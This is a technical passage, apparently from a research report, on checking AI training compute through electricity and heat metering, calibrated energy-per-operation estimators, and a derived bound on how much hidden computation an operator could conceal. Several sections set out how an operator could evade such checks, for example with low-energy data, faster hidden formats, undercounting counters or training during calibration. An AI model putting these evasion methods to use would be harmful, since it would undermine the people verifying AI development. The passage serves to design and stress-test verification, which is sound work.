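PUE can help show when a listed power figure isn't a site's actual power use. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which proposes a way to measure the computing capacity of AI clusters, examined a small installation listed at 180 kilowatts. Its computing equipment needed only about 54.5 kilowatts, which would imply a PUE of 3.3, far above any permitted grade. The paper concluded that 180 kilowatts was the design capacity of the electrical supply, and that the site probably used about 68 kilowatts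 (54.5 × 1.25).

PUE changes with the weather and the load, and the operator usually supplies both numbers used to calculate it. PUE also leaves out losses in server fans and power supplies, which normally count as computing equipment.

Suppose a verifier knows that a site draws 100 megawatts and that its PUE is between 1.2 and 1.3. The computing equipment then receives between 77 and 83 megawatts. If AI chips use 60–70% of that, they draw between 46 and 58 megawatts. The 60–70% is an assumption, although van der Vlugt and colleagues cite a figure of more than 64% for GPUs in supercomputers. The verifier's estimate for the chips is therefore about 52 megawatts ± 12%, even though the site's meter is accurate to 0.5%.

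Meters on every chip would remove that subtraction, but their errors could still affect the total. If 10,000 sensors are each off by up to 5% in random directions, the errors almost cancel, but a shared fault that makes them all read 5% low makes the total 5% low. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) warns that the error margins of separate component meters add up over time. Baker and colleagues suggest one sensor per rack as a compromise, which would have larger error bars than one per chip but need far less equipment. A verifier with both rack and site meters could check them against each other.

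### Heat as a second measurement

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. The chip stores almost no energy, and the signals it sends down network cables carry very little away. The cooling system therefore has to remove heat at about the rate the electrical system delivers power, and a verifier can measure that heat with different instruments from those used for the electricity.

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant enters cool, picks up heat from metal plates on the chips and leaves warmer. The power it carries away is:

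P = mass flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

The heat capacity of water is about 4,180 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius. If 3 kilograms of water flow through a rack each second (about 180 litres a minute), entering at 40 °C and leaving at 50 °C, the water carries away 3 × 4,180 × 10 = 125,400 watts, or about 125 kilowatts. That is close to the 130 kilowatts that 72 Rubin GPUs would draw at 1.8 kilowatts each.

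The temperature rise is usually the hardest part to measure well. A standard industrial platinum thermometer (class A) can be wrong by almost 0.25 °C at these temperatures. If the inlet thermometer reads high and the outlet thermometer reads low by that much, the measured rise is 9.5 °C instead of 10, an error of about 5%. A good flow meter might add another 1%. At worst, the result would be off by about 6%, or 7 kilowatts, as much as four of those GPUs draw. With a rise of only 5 °C, the thermometer error alone would be about 10%. Makers of heat meters for buildings already calibrate the two thermometers as a pair, which removes much of this error.

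Many cooling systems mix the water with glycol, an antifreeze, which lowers the heat that each litre carries by a few per cent. A verifier that assumed pure water would overestimate the power, so it would need to test a sample of the coolant. It would also need to account for air-cooled parts, which often include network equipment and power supplies. Heat readings lag behind changes in power because the metal and water take time to warm up, but this hardly matters over a day.

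Heat readings are mainly useful for checking that the electricity record is complete. If a rack's electricity meter shows 90 kilowatts but the coolant carries away 125, either a sensor is wrong or some power is bypassing the meter. Baker and colleagues suggest using heat emissions only as a rough check on the power reading, alongside a look at the cooling and electrical equipment. Heat gives no further information about operations, because a joule of heat is consistent with the same range of operation counts as a joule of electricity.

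### Securing the meters and reading them on site

An off-chip meter still sits in the operator's building, so the verifier worries that the operator will alter it, and the operator worries that the verifier has hidden a spying device inside. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, open design and watch its manufacture. The operator could scan the devices before installation and take a random sample apart.

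The verifier could put each meter in a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows visible damage if anyone opens it. Baker and colleagues consider this much easier than building one that is tamper-proof, which would have to stop the attack. Utilities already do something similar on a commercial scale. Elexon's *Code of Practice 2* (2026), part of the British rules for settling electricity bills, has sections on meter sealing and passwords.

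Inspectors can check a random sample of meters instead of opening every enclosure. If an operator had tampered with 100 meters out of 10,000, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming the damage is visible. If there are only a handful of site meters, inspectors could check them all. They would also need to trace the wiring, because a sealed meter doesn't record power from a hidden cable or an unmetered backup generator.

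Inspectors can read the meters without learning much about the operator's business. At nuclear sites, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors read device logs on site while the facility's owner supervises, and Baker and colleagues recommend copying this. The meter would have no internet connection. To calculate a month's energy use, the inspector needs only the energy register's readings at the start and end of the month. A fast recording is more sensitive. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers recovered details of a model's design from a GPU's magnetic emissions, so an operator has good reason to prefer a slow meter.

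### Meter error and conversion error

Suppose the 52 megawatts estimated above powered A100s that were fully busy with matrix multiplication for 30 days. The chips would use 1.35 × 10^14 joules. Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation in fp16, so the operation count would be between 6 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26. A verifier who didn't know the numeric format would have to accept any count between 7 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^26, a 25-fold range. A perfect meter wouldn't narrow either range, because both come from converting joules to operations. That conversion adds at least a factor of 2 to the uncertainty, compared with 0.5% from the utility meter and about 12% from subtracting the power used by other equipment.

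Idle power shows the same pattern on a small scale. Kimpson and colleagues allowed a 41-watt range for an A100's overhead power. Only 8 watts of that came from the ±5% error they assumed for the sensor, and the rest came from the spread between idle states described earlier.

The conversion can be far off, as training tests show. Enskat and Wiesner trained small language models on an A100 and varied the batch size, which is the number of examples the chip processes at once. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 128 raised the chip's average utilisation from 0.4% to 28%, but its power only from 189 to 307 watts. Utilisation rose 70-fold and power 1.6-fold, so energy per operation must have fallen roughly 40-fold.

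Meter error matters only when the verifier knows a lot about the job. Enskat and Wiesner predicted power from utilisation with an average error of about 10% when they used one formula per GPU model. When they used a separate formula for each format and batch size, the error fell to about 1%, below the sensor's own ±5%. For that result, they used known jobs on single cards and tested the formulas on the same data they had fitted them to.

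The table compares the measuring points for a site with 10,000 chips, assuming 8 chips to a server and 72 to a rack.

| Measuring point | What it includes | How often it reads | Typical error | Devices needed | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the chip's board | Chip and memory, sometimes also a processor | Every 100 ms on A100 and H100, every 1 ms on AMD's energy counter | About ±5% | None, already fitted | Operator |
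| Probe on the supply cable or slot | One card | Up to 20,000 times a second | About ±3% | 10,000 or more | Verifier, if sealed |
| Built-in server meter | Chips, processors, memory, fans, network cards | 1 to 1,000 times a second | ±1–5% | None where already fitted, otherwise 1,250 | Operator |
| Rack meter | All the servers in a rack and their power supplies | About once a second | About ±1% | About 140 | Verifier, if sealed |
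| Coolant flow and temperature | Heat that the liquid carries away | Lags by minutes | Up to about ±6% | About 140 sets | Verifier, if sealed |
| Utility meter | The whole site, including cooling | Every half hour in Britain | ±0.1–0.5% | A few | Utility or metering company |

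## Estimating operations from energy when the operator is not hiding anything

The 25-fold spread in energy per operation on an A100 applies when the verifier knows nothing about the job. A verifier who can run test jobs on the same machine can measure the energy per operation instead of assuming it. Baker and colleagues suggested a version of this in 2025, in which a chip's operations are estimated from its power draw and its energy efficiency, and the efficiency is inferred from reference tests and readings such as temperature. They thought the error might be small for any given workload.

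In calibration, the verifier runs jobs with known operation counts, records the energy each one uses, and fits a formula that relates the two. The verifier then uses the formula to estimate the operation counts of other jobs from their energy use alone. To test the formula's accuracy, the verifier applies it to jobs with known counts that were not used in the fitting.

The known counts come from the sizes of the matrices, as in the A100 tests. PyTorch has a tool that records the shape of every matrix as a program runs and adds up the operations. It counts model operations because it works from the matrix shapes, not from what the circuits do.

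### The estimator

One researcher, supported by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, tried this in two experiments in 2026. The fullest version of the formula is:

Operations (in trillions) = (E_net − e_mem × D_mem − e_link × D_link − P_fixed × t) / e_op

- E_net is the energy the chips used during the job, in joules, after subtracting what they would have used sitting idle.
- D_mem is the data moved between the chips and their main memory, in terabytes, and e_mem is the energy per terabyte.
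- D_link is the data sent between chips, and e_link is the energy per terabyte for that.
- P_fixed is the extra power that any running job draws regardless of its size, and t is the job's length in seconds.
- e_op is the energy per trillion operations. One joule per trillion operations is the same as one picojoule per operation.

The researcher measured the idle power directly and fitted the energy costs and P_fixed to the calibration jobs.

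In an example with made-up round numbers, two chips together draw 500 watts for ten minutes and would draw 80 watts idle, so E_net is 420 × 600 = 252,000 joules. They move 300 terabytes to and from memory at 100 joules per terabyte (30,000 joules) and 10 terabytes between the chips at the same rate (1,000 joules). Fixed overhead of 20 watts uses another 12,000 joules. That leaves 209,000 joules for arithmetic. At 2.5 joules per trillion operations, the estimate is about 84,000 trillion operations, or 8.4 × 10^16.

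### Results on a small board and on two data-centre chips

The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, an Nvidia single-board computer that draws at most 25 watts. The test jobs trained small language models on random tokens (words and word fragments), so they did the same kind of arithmetic as real training without producing a useful model. The researcher kept only the 21 of 26 jobs in which the GPU was active at least 80% of the time, since a real developer would want to keep its chips busy. All 21 ran in 32-bit floating point (fp32).

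The researcher fitted the formula to 14 randomly chosen jobs, predicted the other seven, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The mean error was 4.5%, with almost no overall bias. In 59% of the splits, at least one job was more than 10% off, but a few badly predicted jobs could produce a rate that high. If just two of the 21 jobs were always badly predicted, at least one of them would land in the test group 57% of the time.

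The second experiment used more realistic AI hardware, two V100s joined by a fast link. V100s are data-centre GPUs from the generation before the A100. Each chip held a full copy of the model, and the two averaged their updates after every step. The researcher ran 88 training configurations ten times each, all in fp16, with models from 3 to 32 layers deep. Each calibration used two thirds of the configurations, and the test used the rest.

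| Estimator on two V100s | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and link traffic | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

Adding signals made the simple formula worse, probably in part because of the memory reading. This reading gives the share of time that the memory interface was active. The researcher converted it to terabytes by assuming the maximum transfer speed, which gives only a rough estimate of how much data moved. A formula with more constants to fit can also fit noise in the calibration jobs.

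The neural network did best, but it uses memory and link readings that come from inside the chips. For a verifier with only a power meter, the relevant figure is the 12.9% error. That is a median, so half of the configurations did worse, and many of the three-signal estimates were more than 20% off. The Jetson's 4.5% is a mean, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

These errors may not shrink over a long training run, because a run repeats nearly the same step on every chip. If the formula is 13% off for that configuration, it will probably still be about 13% off after a month. If the verifier estimates that a run used 9 × 10^24 operations, an error of that size means the true count could be above or below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

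Jobs that the researcher designed to mislead the V100 estimator raised its median error to about 25%, and in the worst case it under-reported operations by 41%. A determined operator could hide considerably more than that.

### Why the errors are much smaller than the 25-fold spread

The experiments held fixed most of the things that make energy per operation vary. The biggest is numeric format, and each experiment used only one. On the A100, knowing that a job ran in fp16 cuts the spread in energy per operation from 25-fold to about twofold. If the format is unknown, an estimator calibrated on fp16 jobs could report around nine times too many operations for an fp32 job on the same chip.

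The 80% rule also helped by excluding jobs that leave the chip idle much of the time. In those jobs, overhead power raises the average energy per operation.

Calibrating and testing on the same machine removes another source of error. If the power sensor reads 5% low, the fitted energy per operation will also be 5% low, and the two errors cancel when the verifier divides the measured energy by the energy per operation. This works because each card's percentage error stays steady, as the sensor tests described earlier showed.

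The calibration jobs also closely resembled the test jobs. All of them trained the same type of language model with the same script, so the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic probably didn't vary much. Differences in model shape and batch size can by themselves account for roughly the remaining 10–15%.

A calibration can be inaccurate on another machine, even one with the same model of chip. In a test in *Wattchmen*, AccelWattch, an older energy model fitted to V100s, missed by 32% on average on V100s in a different computing centre, about twice the error its makers had reported. The V100s there had a higher power limit and a higher top clock speed. Water-cooled V100s also used 12% less energy than air-cooled ones on the same five programs. A verifier would therefore need to calibrate on the operator's own machines, under their normal conditions. That requires cooperation, and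 Kimpson and colleagues point out that researchers fitted most existing power models in cooperative conditions.

### Built-in sensors and model operations

Both experiments took power readings from the sensors on the boards, not from an outside meter, and the V100 estimator used Nvidia's own software to read them. The monitoring program also relied on the chip's reported GPU utilisation to decide when a job had started and finished. The experiments therefore show that energy mostly tracks operations under these conditions, but they don't test a measurement that the operator can't tamper with. An external probe on the supply cable could replace the power sensor fairly easily, at least on cards that have a cable, but the verifier would also need to work out from the power trace when each job began and ended.

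Electricity use depends on hardware operations, but the researcher calibrated against model operations. This makes no difference if every job repeats the same share of its work. If instead the verifier calibrates on jobs that repeat nothing, and the operator's real run recomputes all of its forward passes once, the estimator would overstate the run's model operations by about a third, although the operator has done nothing wrong.

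Calibrating against hardware operations would make more sense for checking an on-chip counter, because the counter would tally those operations. An independent count of them is harder to get, since the verifier can't calculate it from the matrix shapes without also knowing what the chip repeated.

### Predicting energy from an operation count

A verifier can also run the check in the other direction, by calculating how much electricity the operator's declared operations should have used and comparing the result with the meter reading. There is more research on this direction, mainly because people want to forecast the electricity use and carbon emissions of AI.

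Researchers still disagree about how well operation counts predict energy, as *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) notes. In *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), language models that needed more operations used more energy when looking for security flaws, but not when looking for duplicated code. More encouragingly, *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a formula based on FLOPs, fitted to some image-generating models, carried over to models with a different design and from the A100 to the A6000, a workstation GPU.

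The simplest way to predict a chip's energy use is to multiply its operation count by its rated energy per operation, which is its rated power divided by its rated speed. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025) tested this on an A6000 running language models in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*. The chip's ratings of 300 watts and 309.7 trillion operations a second give 0.97 pJ per operation. They simulated three records of real requests, using either vLLM, software for serving language models efficiently, or plain PyTorch. In every case the chip used more energy than the ratings predicted.

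| Type of request | Excess over prediction, vLLM | Excess over prediction, PyTorch | Implied pJ per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 64% | 507% | 1.6 to 5.9 |
| Longer conversations | 64% | 490% | 1.6 to 5.7 |
| Code completion | 27% | 103% | 1.2 to 2.0 |

The last column converts their percentages into energy per model operation, which ranges from 1.2 to 5.9 pJ on one type of chip with the same 16-bit format. Much of this nearly fivefold range arises because language models produce one token at a time, and at each step the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Good software keeps the chip busier by handling many requests together. An honest operator with poor software could therefore appear to be doing several times the declared work.

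Adding a separate term for memory traffic helps. In *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026) estimate the energy an H100 uses to answer a request as 0.52 pJ per operation plus 11.68 pJ for every bit moved to or from main memory, with correction factors for larger models. For requests with 500 tokens in and 500 out, their estimates were off by 5% to 27% in four comparisons with measured energy use. They had tuned the correction factors to measurements from the same study, so this wasn't a blind test. Their formula gave identical estimates for a 70-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter model, but the larger one used 30% more energy.

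A more basic problem with using this formula for verification is that it assumes six operations per parameter for each token. That is the usual figure for training, but a finished model answering a request does only the forward pass, which takes about two. The correction factors can compensate for a difference like this, so a formula can get the energy roughly right while its operation count is three times too high.

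In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025), Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues measured the power of whole servers, each with eight H100s, during training. They fitted a curve in which power rises from its idle level towards a ceiling as the number of operations per training step grows, then multiplied the predicted power by the run's duration to estimate its energy use. The average error was about 11% on the runs used for fitting and 5.4% on four new ones. Using the rated power of the chips or the whole server gave errors of 27% and 37% respectively.

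The operation count doesn't seem to have contributed much to that accuracy, though. The seven runs Newkirk and colleagues used for the final fit drew between 5.8 and 7.8 kilowatts per server on average. Guessing 6.7 kilowatts for all seven would have missed by about 9%. Servers that are busy training draw similar amounts of power, so most of the prediction comes from the length of the run, which they already knew. This is a problem for a verifier, because two runs of the same length and power could have quite different operation counts.

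They also left out one run as an outlier. It trained an image classifier in small batches that kept the GPUs only 36% busy, and it used 123 kWh. The same type of model trained in batches eight times as large used 30 kWh. If both runs went through the images the same number of times, they did about the same arithmetic, but the small-batch run used about four times as much energy. Leaving it out is reasonable for forecasting typical electricity use, but a verifier would have to account for runs like it.

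The most accurate predictions use much more detail than a total operation count. *Wattchmen* counts how many times a program executes each type of instruction. After refitting for each chip, its average error was 14% on V100s, 11% on A100s and 12% on H100s. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) splits a program into its main routines and estimates how long each part of the chip is busy. Its power predictions were off by 8% on the A100 and by 7% on the H100, even though it used no measurements from the H100. The error was 13% on the L40S, which uses a different kind of memory.

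Lee and colleagues show why a total isn't enough. Two groups of matrix multiplications with the same number of work blocks drew 197 and 236 watts, because one group's data was more often in the on-chip cache. Their method also has to predict how long a program takes, and that prediction was off by 11% on the A100. An energy prediction combines power and time, so it could be further off than either. Both methods also require detailed information about what the program does, which an AI developer would probably not want to give a verifier.

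## How much hidden computation an energy reading cannot rule out

The calibrated estimates above were off by roughly 5% to 15% when nobody was trying to distort them. An operator hiding computation could choose number formats, data and idle periods that keep total electricity use looking normal. The verifier then needs to know the largest amount of undeclared work that the reading could conceal, in addition to a best estimate.

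Kimpson and colleagues derived a formula for the hidden-compute bound, β, in October 2026 and evaluated it with their A100 measurements. β is the largest amount of hidden work that an energy reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could have done in the declared format over the same period. On the A100, β is 1.16 in the worst case, even when the verifier has confirmed the format of the declared work. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may run in a faster format than the declared work.

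### The test

Suppose a verifier meters one chip for T seconds. The energy goes to declared work, hidden work and overhead:

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_hid × C_hid + E₀

- E is the total energy on the meter, in joules.
- C_dec is the number of operations the operator declares, and r_dec is their average energy per operation.
- C_hid is the number of hidden operations, and r_hid is their average energy per operation.
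- E₀ is the overhead energy.

The verifier knows only E and C_dec. Laboratory tests give it a range for r_dec, from r_low to r_high, and for E₀, from E₀,low to E₀,high. The operator decides where in those ranges the chip's actual values fall.

An honest job might happen to use the most demanding data on a chip with the highest overhead. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to accept any reading up to that level:

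E ≤ r_high × C_dec + E₀,high

The test looks only for readings that are too high, because hidden operations always add energy.

Kimpson and colleagues make two assumptions in the verifier's favour. They assume that nobody can forge the meter reading and that its random noise averages out over a long period. They also assume that the declared work ran, which the verifier would need to check separately because a power meter can't confirm it.

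### The energy limit

Putting the energy equation into the test and solving for the hidden operations gives:

C_hid ≤ [(r_high − r_dec) × C_dec + (E₀,high − E₀)] / r_hid

An operator that wants to hide as much computation as possible maximizes the right-hand side. It runs the declared work on data that takes little energy to process, so r_dec falls to r_low, and keeps the overhead at E₀,low. The verifier still has to allow for the high values, so the operator can use the difference for hidden work. It also chooses hidden operations that use the least energy, so that the spare joules cover more of them.

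Operation counts are easier to compare as shares of capacity. Let F_max be the chip's rated speed in the declared format, so its capacity over the period is F_max × T. Let h be the declared work as a share of that capacity. Dividing both sides by the capacity gives the energy limit:

hidden work ≤ s × h + b

where s = (r_high − r_low) / r_hid and b = ΔP₀ / (r_hid × F_max)

Here r_hid is the lowest energy a hidden operation can use, and ΔP₀ is the width of the overhead range in watts. The s × h term is the slack in the declared work, which grows with h because every declared operation adds uncertainty about energy. The b term is the slack in the overhead, which exists even if the operator declares nothing.

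The metering time T cancels out, so a month of metering leaves the same fraction of capacity unexplained as an hour does. Metering for longer reduces random noise in the meter, but it doesn't help with an operator who keeps exploiting the same ranges.

The derivation requires only that each hidden operation add at least r_hid joules, even if power doesn't rise exactly linearly with speed across every kind of work. This means r_hid must be the extra energy of one more operation, without any overhead. Kimpson and colleagues used 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty on the 0.53 pJ they measured for int8 operations on zeros. Using the A100's lowest average, 0.786 pJ, would lower the worst case from 1.16 to 0.92 and make the verifier too confident.

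### The capacity limit and the worst case

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, even at the chip's rated speed, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. Let γ be the rated speed in the hidden format divided by the rated speed in the declared format. The capacity limit is then:

hidden work ≤ (1 − h) × γ

β is the smaller of the two limits at a given h. The energy limit rises as the operator declares more work, because there is more to hide behind. The capacity limit falls, because there is less room on the chip. The operator controls h, so a cautious verifier has to assume the h that allows the most hidden work, and that is where the two lines cross:

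s × h + b = (1 − h) × γ

Solving for h gives h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ), and putting that back into either limit gives:

β* = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ)

The operator would run out of spare energy first to the left of the crossing, and out of time first to the right. If b is larger than γ, the lines don't cross, the worst case is an operator that declares nothing, and β equals γ.

### The A100 figures

The declared work in the calculation is fp16, which uses 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, and the verifier is assumed to have confirmed that format. Without that check, the full 25-fold range would apply, and the energy reading would hardly constrain anything.

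- s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14
- b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion operations a second) ≈ 0.26
- γ = 2, because Nvidia rates the A100 twice as fast in int8 as in fp16

These give β* ≈ 1.16 at h ≈ 0.42.

An A100 running at its rated speed could do 1.12 × 10^18 fp16 operations in an hour. Suppose the operator declares 42% of that, or 4.7 × 10^17. If the declared operations use 1.10 pJ each but the verifier has to allow for 2.19 pJ, the operator could use about 515,000 joules for hidden work. The 41.2-watt overhead range adds another 148,000 joules over the hour. At 0.51 pJ per operation, the combined 663,000 joules are enough for 1.3 × 10^18 hidden int8 operations, nearly three times the declared number. The chip would have just enough time to run them at its rated int8 speed in the remaining 58% of the hour.

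Declaring 42% of capacity wouldn't look odd. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week review of Nvidia's own clusters in which 35–50% utilisation counted as healthy for training. β is at least 1.0 throughout that range, but the clusters averaged about 20% utilisation, where β is 0.69.

A chip running declared work at its full rated speed would have a β of zero, but real jobs don't get there.

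Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of an A100's capacity without failing the test, so the true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

### A counter that reads zero, low or high

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator declares the operations. Their formula also applies if the count comes from an on-chip counter, though they don't work out that case. The counted operations then replace the declared work, and any operations the counter missed are hidden work.

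If the counter reads zero, h is zero and only b is left. For the lowest-energy operations, int8 multiplications of zeros, b is about 0.26 of capacity, which the chip could do in about three hours a day at its rated int8 speed. But multiplying zeros does no useful work. The Pythia transformer layer that Kimpson and colleagues tested used at least 2.53 pJ for each extra operation, which gives a b of only about 0.05.

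A counter that reads low is much harder to catch. This table shows how many operations a counter could miss without the energy reading revealing it, as a share of the A100's fp16 capacity. It uses the energy and overhead figures above, and the fp16 column uses 0.76 pJ per hidden operation.

| Counter reading (share of capacity) | Missed int8 operations on zeros | Missed fp16 operations on zeros | Missed transformer work |
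|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

When the counter reads 0.2 of the chip's capacity, the chip might really have done 0.34 if the missed work was transformer work, or 0.89 if it was int8 multiplications of zeros. At a reading of 0.4, the missed transformer work could be more than half as large as the counted work. Energy is therefore better at exposing a dead counter than one that someone has altered to undercount. A busy A100 with a dead counter still draws 300 to 400 watts, and no idle state in the measurements accounts for more than 101. An altered counter still reports some of the work, and uncertainty about how much energy that work used can hide the operations left out.

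However, the operator can't get all of this room just by editing the counter. Counted work on ordinary data already uses close to 2.19 pJ per operation and has almost no slack, so the energy limit falls back towards b whatever the counter value. To reach the larger figures, the operator would have to fill the counted work with zeros or repeated values, which might make the work useless. But a verifier can't tell from an energy reading what data the chip multiplied, and so can't assume the data were ordinary if they want a guarantee.

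If a counter reads too high, the assumption that the declared work really ran is false. Each counted operation that never ran uses no energy but raises the energy the verifier will accept by up to 2.19 pJ. An operator could get the same result by declaring one job twice, or by submitting code with extra calculations that the operator never executed.

Large overcounts also happen by accident. Pedersen and colleagues found a training job on 288 GPUs whose software reported 54% utilisation, but hardware counters measured 26%. The software calculated operations from the model's design, using a formula that didn't fit that design. If an A100 had those two figures, a verifier who believed the 54% would calculate a β of 0.91, because the chip would seem to have little time left. At the true 26%, the chip would have enough spare time and energy for a β of 1.49.

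### What narrows the bound

The verifier can shrink β by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the effect of several such steps, each added to the ones before it. The last column multiplies their figures by the fp16 capacity of 10,000 A100s over 90 days, about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming every chip behaves like the one they tested.

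| What the verifier knows or assumes | β* | Possible hidden operations, 10,000 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the declared work | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Also re-executes declared work, clock unknown | about 1 | about 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Re-executes declared work, clock known | 0.34 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Also assumes hidden work costs as much as the tested transformer layer | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
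| Also rules out the overhead of a cold chip | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

**Re-execution** means that the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work on hardware it trusts. For a training run, it could start from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), repeat the steps to the next, and see whether it gets about the same result. This tests whether the declared work happened. It also measures the energy per operation on the real data, so the operator can no longer overstate how demanding its data were.

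The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ then shrinks to the remaining difference between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed 0.05 pJ, a little more than the 2–3% differences they found among A100s. That reduces s from 2.14 to about 0.1 and β* to 0.34. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, which they suggest for chips from different makers but nobody has measured, β* would be about 0.54.

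The verifier re-executes the job and measures its energy at one clock speed, but the operator may have run it at another speed and therefore another voltage. A verifier who doesn't know the operator's clock speed has to allow for the full voltage factor of about 1.5, so re-execution reduces β* only from 1.16 to about 1.

There are three proposed ways to find out the clock speed. The chip could report it with a signature that the operator can't fake, the facility could lock every chip to one speed, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the radio waves a circuit emits at its switching frequency. No verifier could use any of these today, so the 0.34 is a target for future systems.

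A verifier might try to avoid the hardware difference by measuring the declared work on the operator's own chips. A related method compares a chip's current with earlier recordings of its declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that this method could miss hidden training, without any sign of a fault, if the operator had secretly run training during those recordings. An energy measurement would probably have the same weakness, because extra work during the measurement would make each declared operation appear to use more energy, which would raise the limit for every later reading.

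Assumptions about the hidden work have a large effect on the energy limit because the whole limit is divided by r_hid. Checks on the declared work can't raise r_hid, since the operator chooses the hidden work and doesn't declare it. The limit falls from 0.34 to 0.071 when r_hid goes from 0.51 pJ to 2.53 pJ, the lower figure for the Pythia layer. The argument for using the higher value is that operations on zeros are no threat, and useful hidden work would look more like a real model.

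That is reasonable, but the 2.53 pJ figure comes from one layer of one model in two configurations. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful work uses at least that much energy per operation. If an operator found useful work that used only 1 pJ per operation, β* at this step would be about 0.18.

The low end of the overhead range comes from a cold card, but a chip that spends the whole period on declared and hidden work can't be in that state. Keeping only the readings taken with a program and its data loaded narrows the range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. This would only change β* from 1.16 to 1.12 at the start of the table, but by the end overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining 0.059. If the verifier could read the overhead directly through a trusted channel on site, β* would fall to about 0.03.

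If the verifier can assume that the hidden work is in fp16, each hidden operation uses at least 0.76 pJ, and γ falls from 2 to 1 because the hidden work is no faster than the declared work. β* then drops from 1.16 to 0.66, or to 0.23 if the verifier also re-executes the declared work at a known clock speed. These figures can't be combined with the transformer step, because the fp16 assumption and the transformer step both replace the same 0.51 pJ.

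For thresholds counted in floating-point operations, 0.66 is arguably the more relevant starting point, because int8 operations aren't floating-point. Kimpson and colleagues also argue that a secret frontier training run would almost certainly use a 16-bit format, since int8 isn't practical for training a frontier model from scratch.

The argument fits the A100 better than newer chips, which have fast circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit floating point. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4 (2025)* describes 8-bit floating point as already popular for training, and reports training language models with billions of parameters in a 4-bit format with accuracy comparable to 8-bit. There is less evidence at the largest scale. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training? (2026)* studied medium-sized models and did not establish whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

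A faster hidden format raises γ. On the Rubin site described earlier, 4-bit training is almost nine times as fast as fp16. If γ were 8.75 and the A100's other figures stayed the same, β* would rise from 1.16 to about 1.9. Rubin's actual β* could be quite different, because its energy per operation also differs from the A100's.

### How far one A100's figures carry

All the energy figures come from one model of chip, with one driver version, at one computing centre. The formula should work for any chip, but each new one would need its own measurements of s and b.

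The readings also came from the chip's built-in energy counter. In practice, a verifier would need a separate meter, which would have its own calibration error. If that meter read 5% low on a chip drawing 380 watts, it would miss 19 watts, enough for another 0.12 of capacity in the operations that use the least energy. That would be a modest addition to 1.16 but a large one to 0.34. A meter accurate to 0.5% would add only about 0.01. If the meter also recorded cooling or power-conversion losses, the overhead range would widen.

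The bound could be too low if an operator runs the chip at a slower clock and a lower voltage. Kimpson and colleagues measured declared work only near the chip's top clock speed. If slowing the clock and lowering the voltage cut the lowest energy per operation by a third for both declared and hidden work, β* would be about 1.5. This is probably an overestimate, because a slower chip also has less capacity for hidden work.

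Other choices make the bound too high. It assumes that the operator can minimize the energy of the declared work, minimize the overhead and use the hidden operations that need the least energy, all in the same period. Nobody has shown that a chip can do this. The bound also uses Nvidia's rated speeds, while the fastest fp16 job in the tests ran at only 79% of its rating. A chip doing only that job would have no time for anything else, yet the formula would still allow hidden work of 0.42. In int8, the tests reached 308 trillion operations a second, less than half the rated speed. With the measured speeds, γ is 1.25 and β* is 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues kept the higher bound from the rated speeds because an operator might have better software than theirs.

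The formula has not been extended to many chips on one meter. Each chip has its own utilisation and spare time, and the operator decides how to spread declared work and number formats among them. Kimpson and colleagues leave this extension as an open problem, so the operation totals for 10,000 chips in the table above are only rough illustrations.

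## Ways the energy record can mislead

The hidden-compute bound assumes that the operator is cheating and that the meter records all the electricity the site uses. In a working data centre, ordinary engineering distorts the record even when nobody is cheating. It can change the energy used per operation, the overhead, the time at which the site draws power, and the share of that power that is metered. Energy per operation and overhead determine how many operations a joule represents, so errors in them persist for as long as the metering does. Timing errors mostly cancel over a month. Unmetered electricity is the most serious problem, because nothing in the record limits how much of it there could be.

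### Operations that use less energy than expected

Every developer wants operations to use less energy, and shorter numeric formats and lower voltages both achieve this. If a verifier has calibrated a site at 1.6 pJ per operation and the operator then moves to settings that use 1.2 pJ, the operator can run a third more operations on the same electricity than the verifier would estimate.

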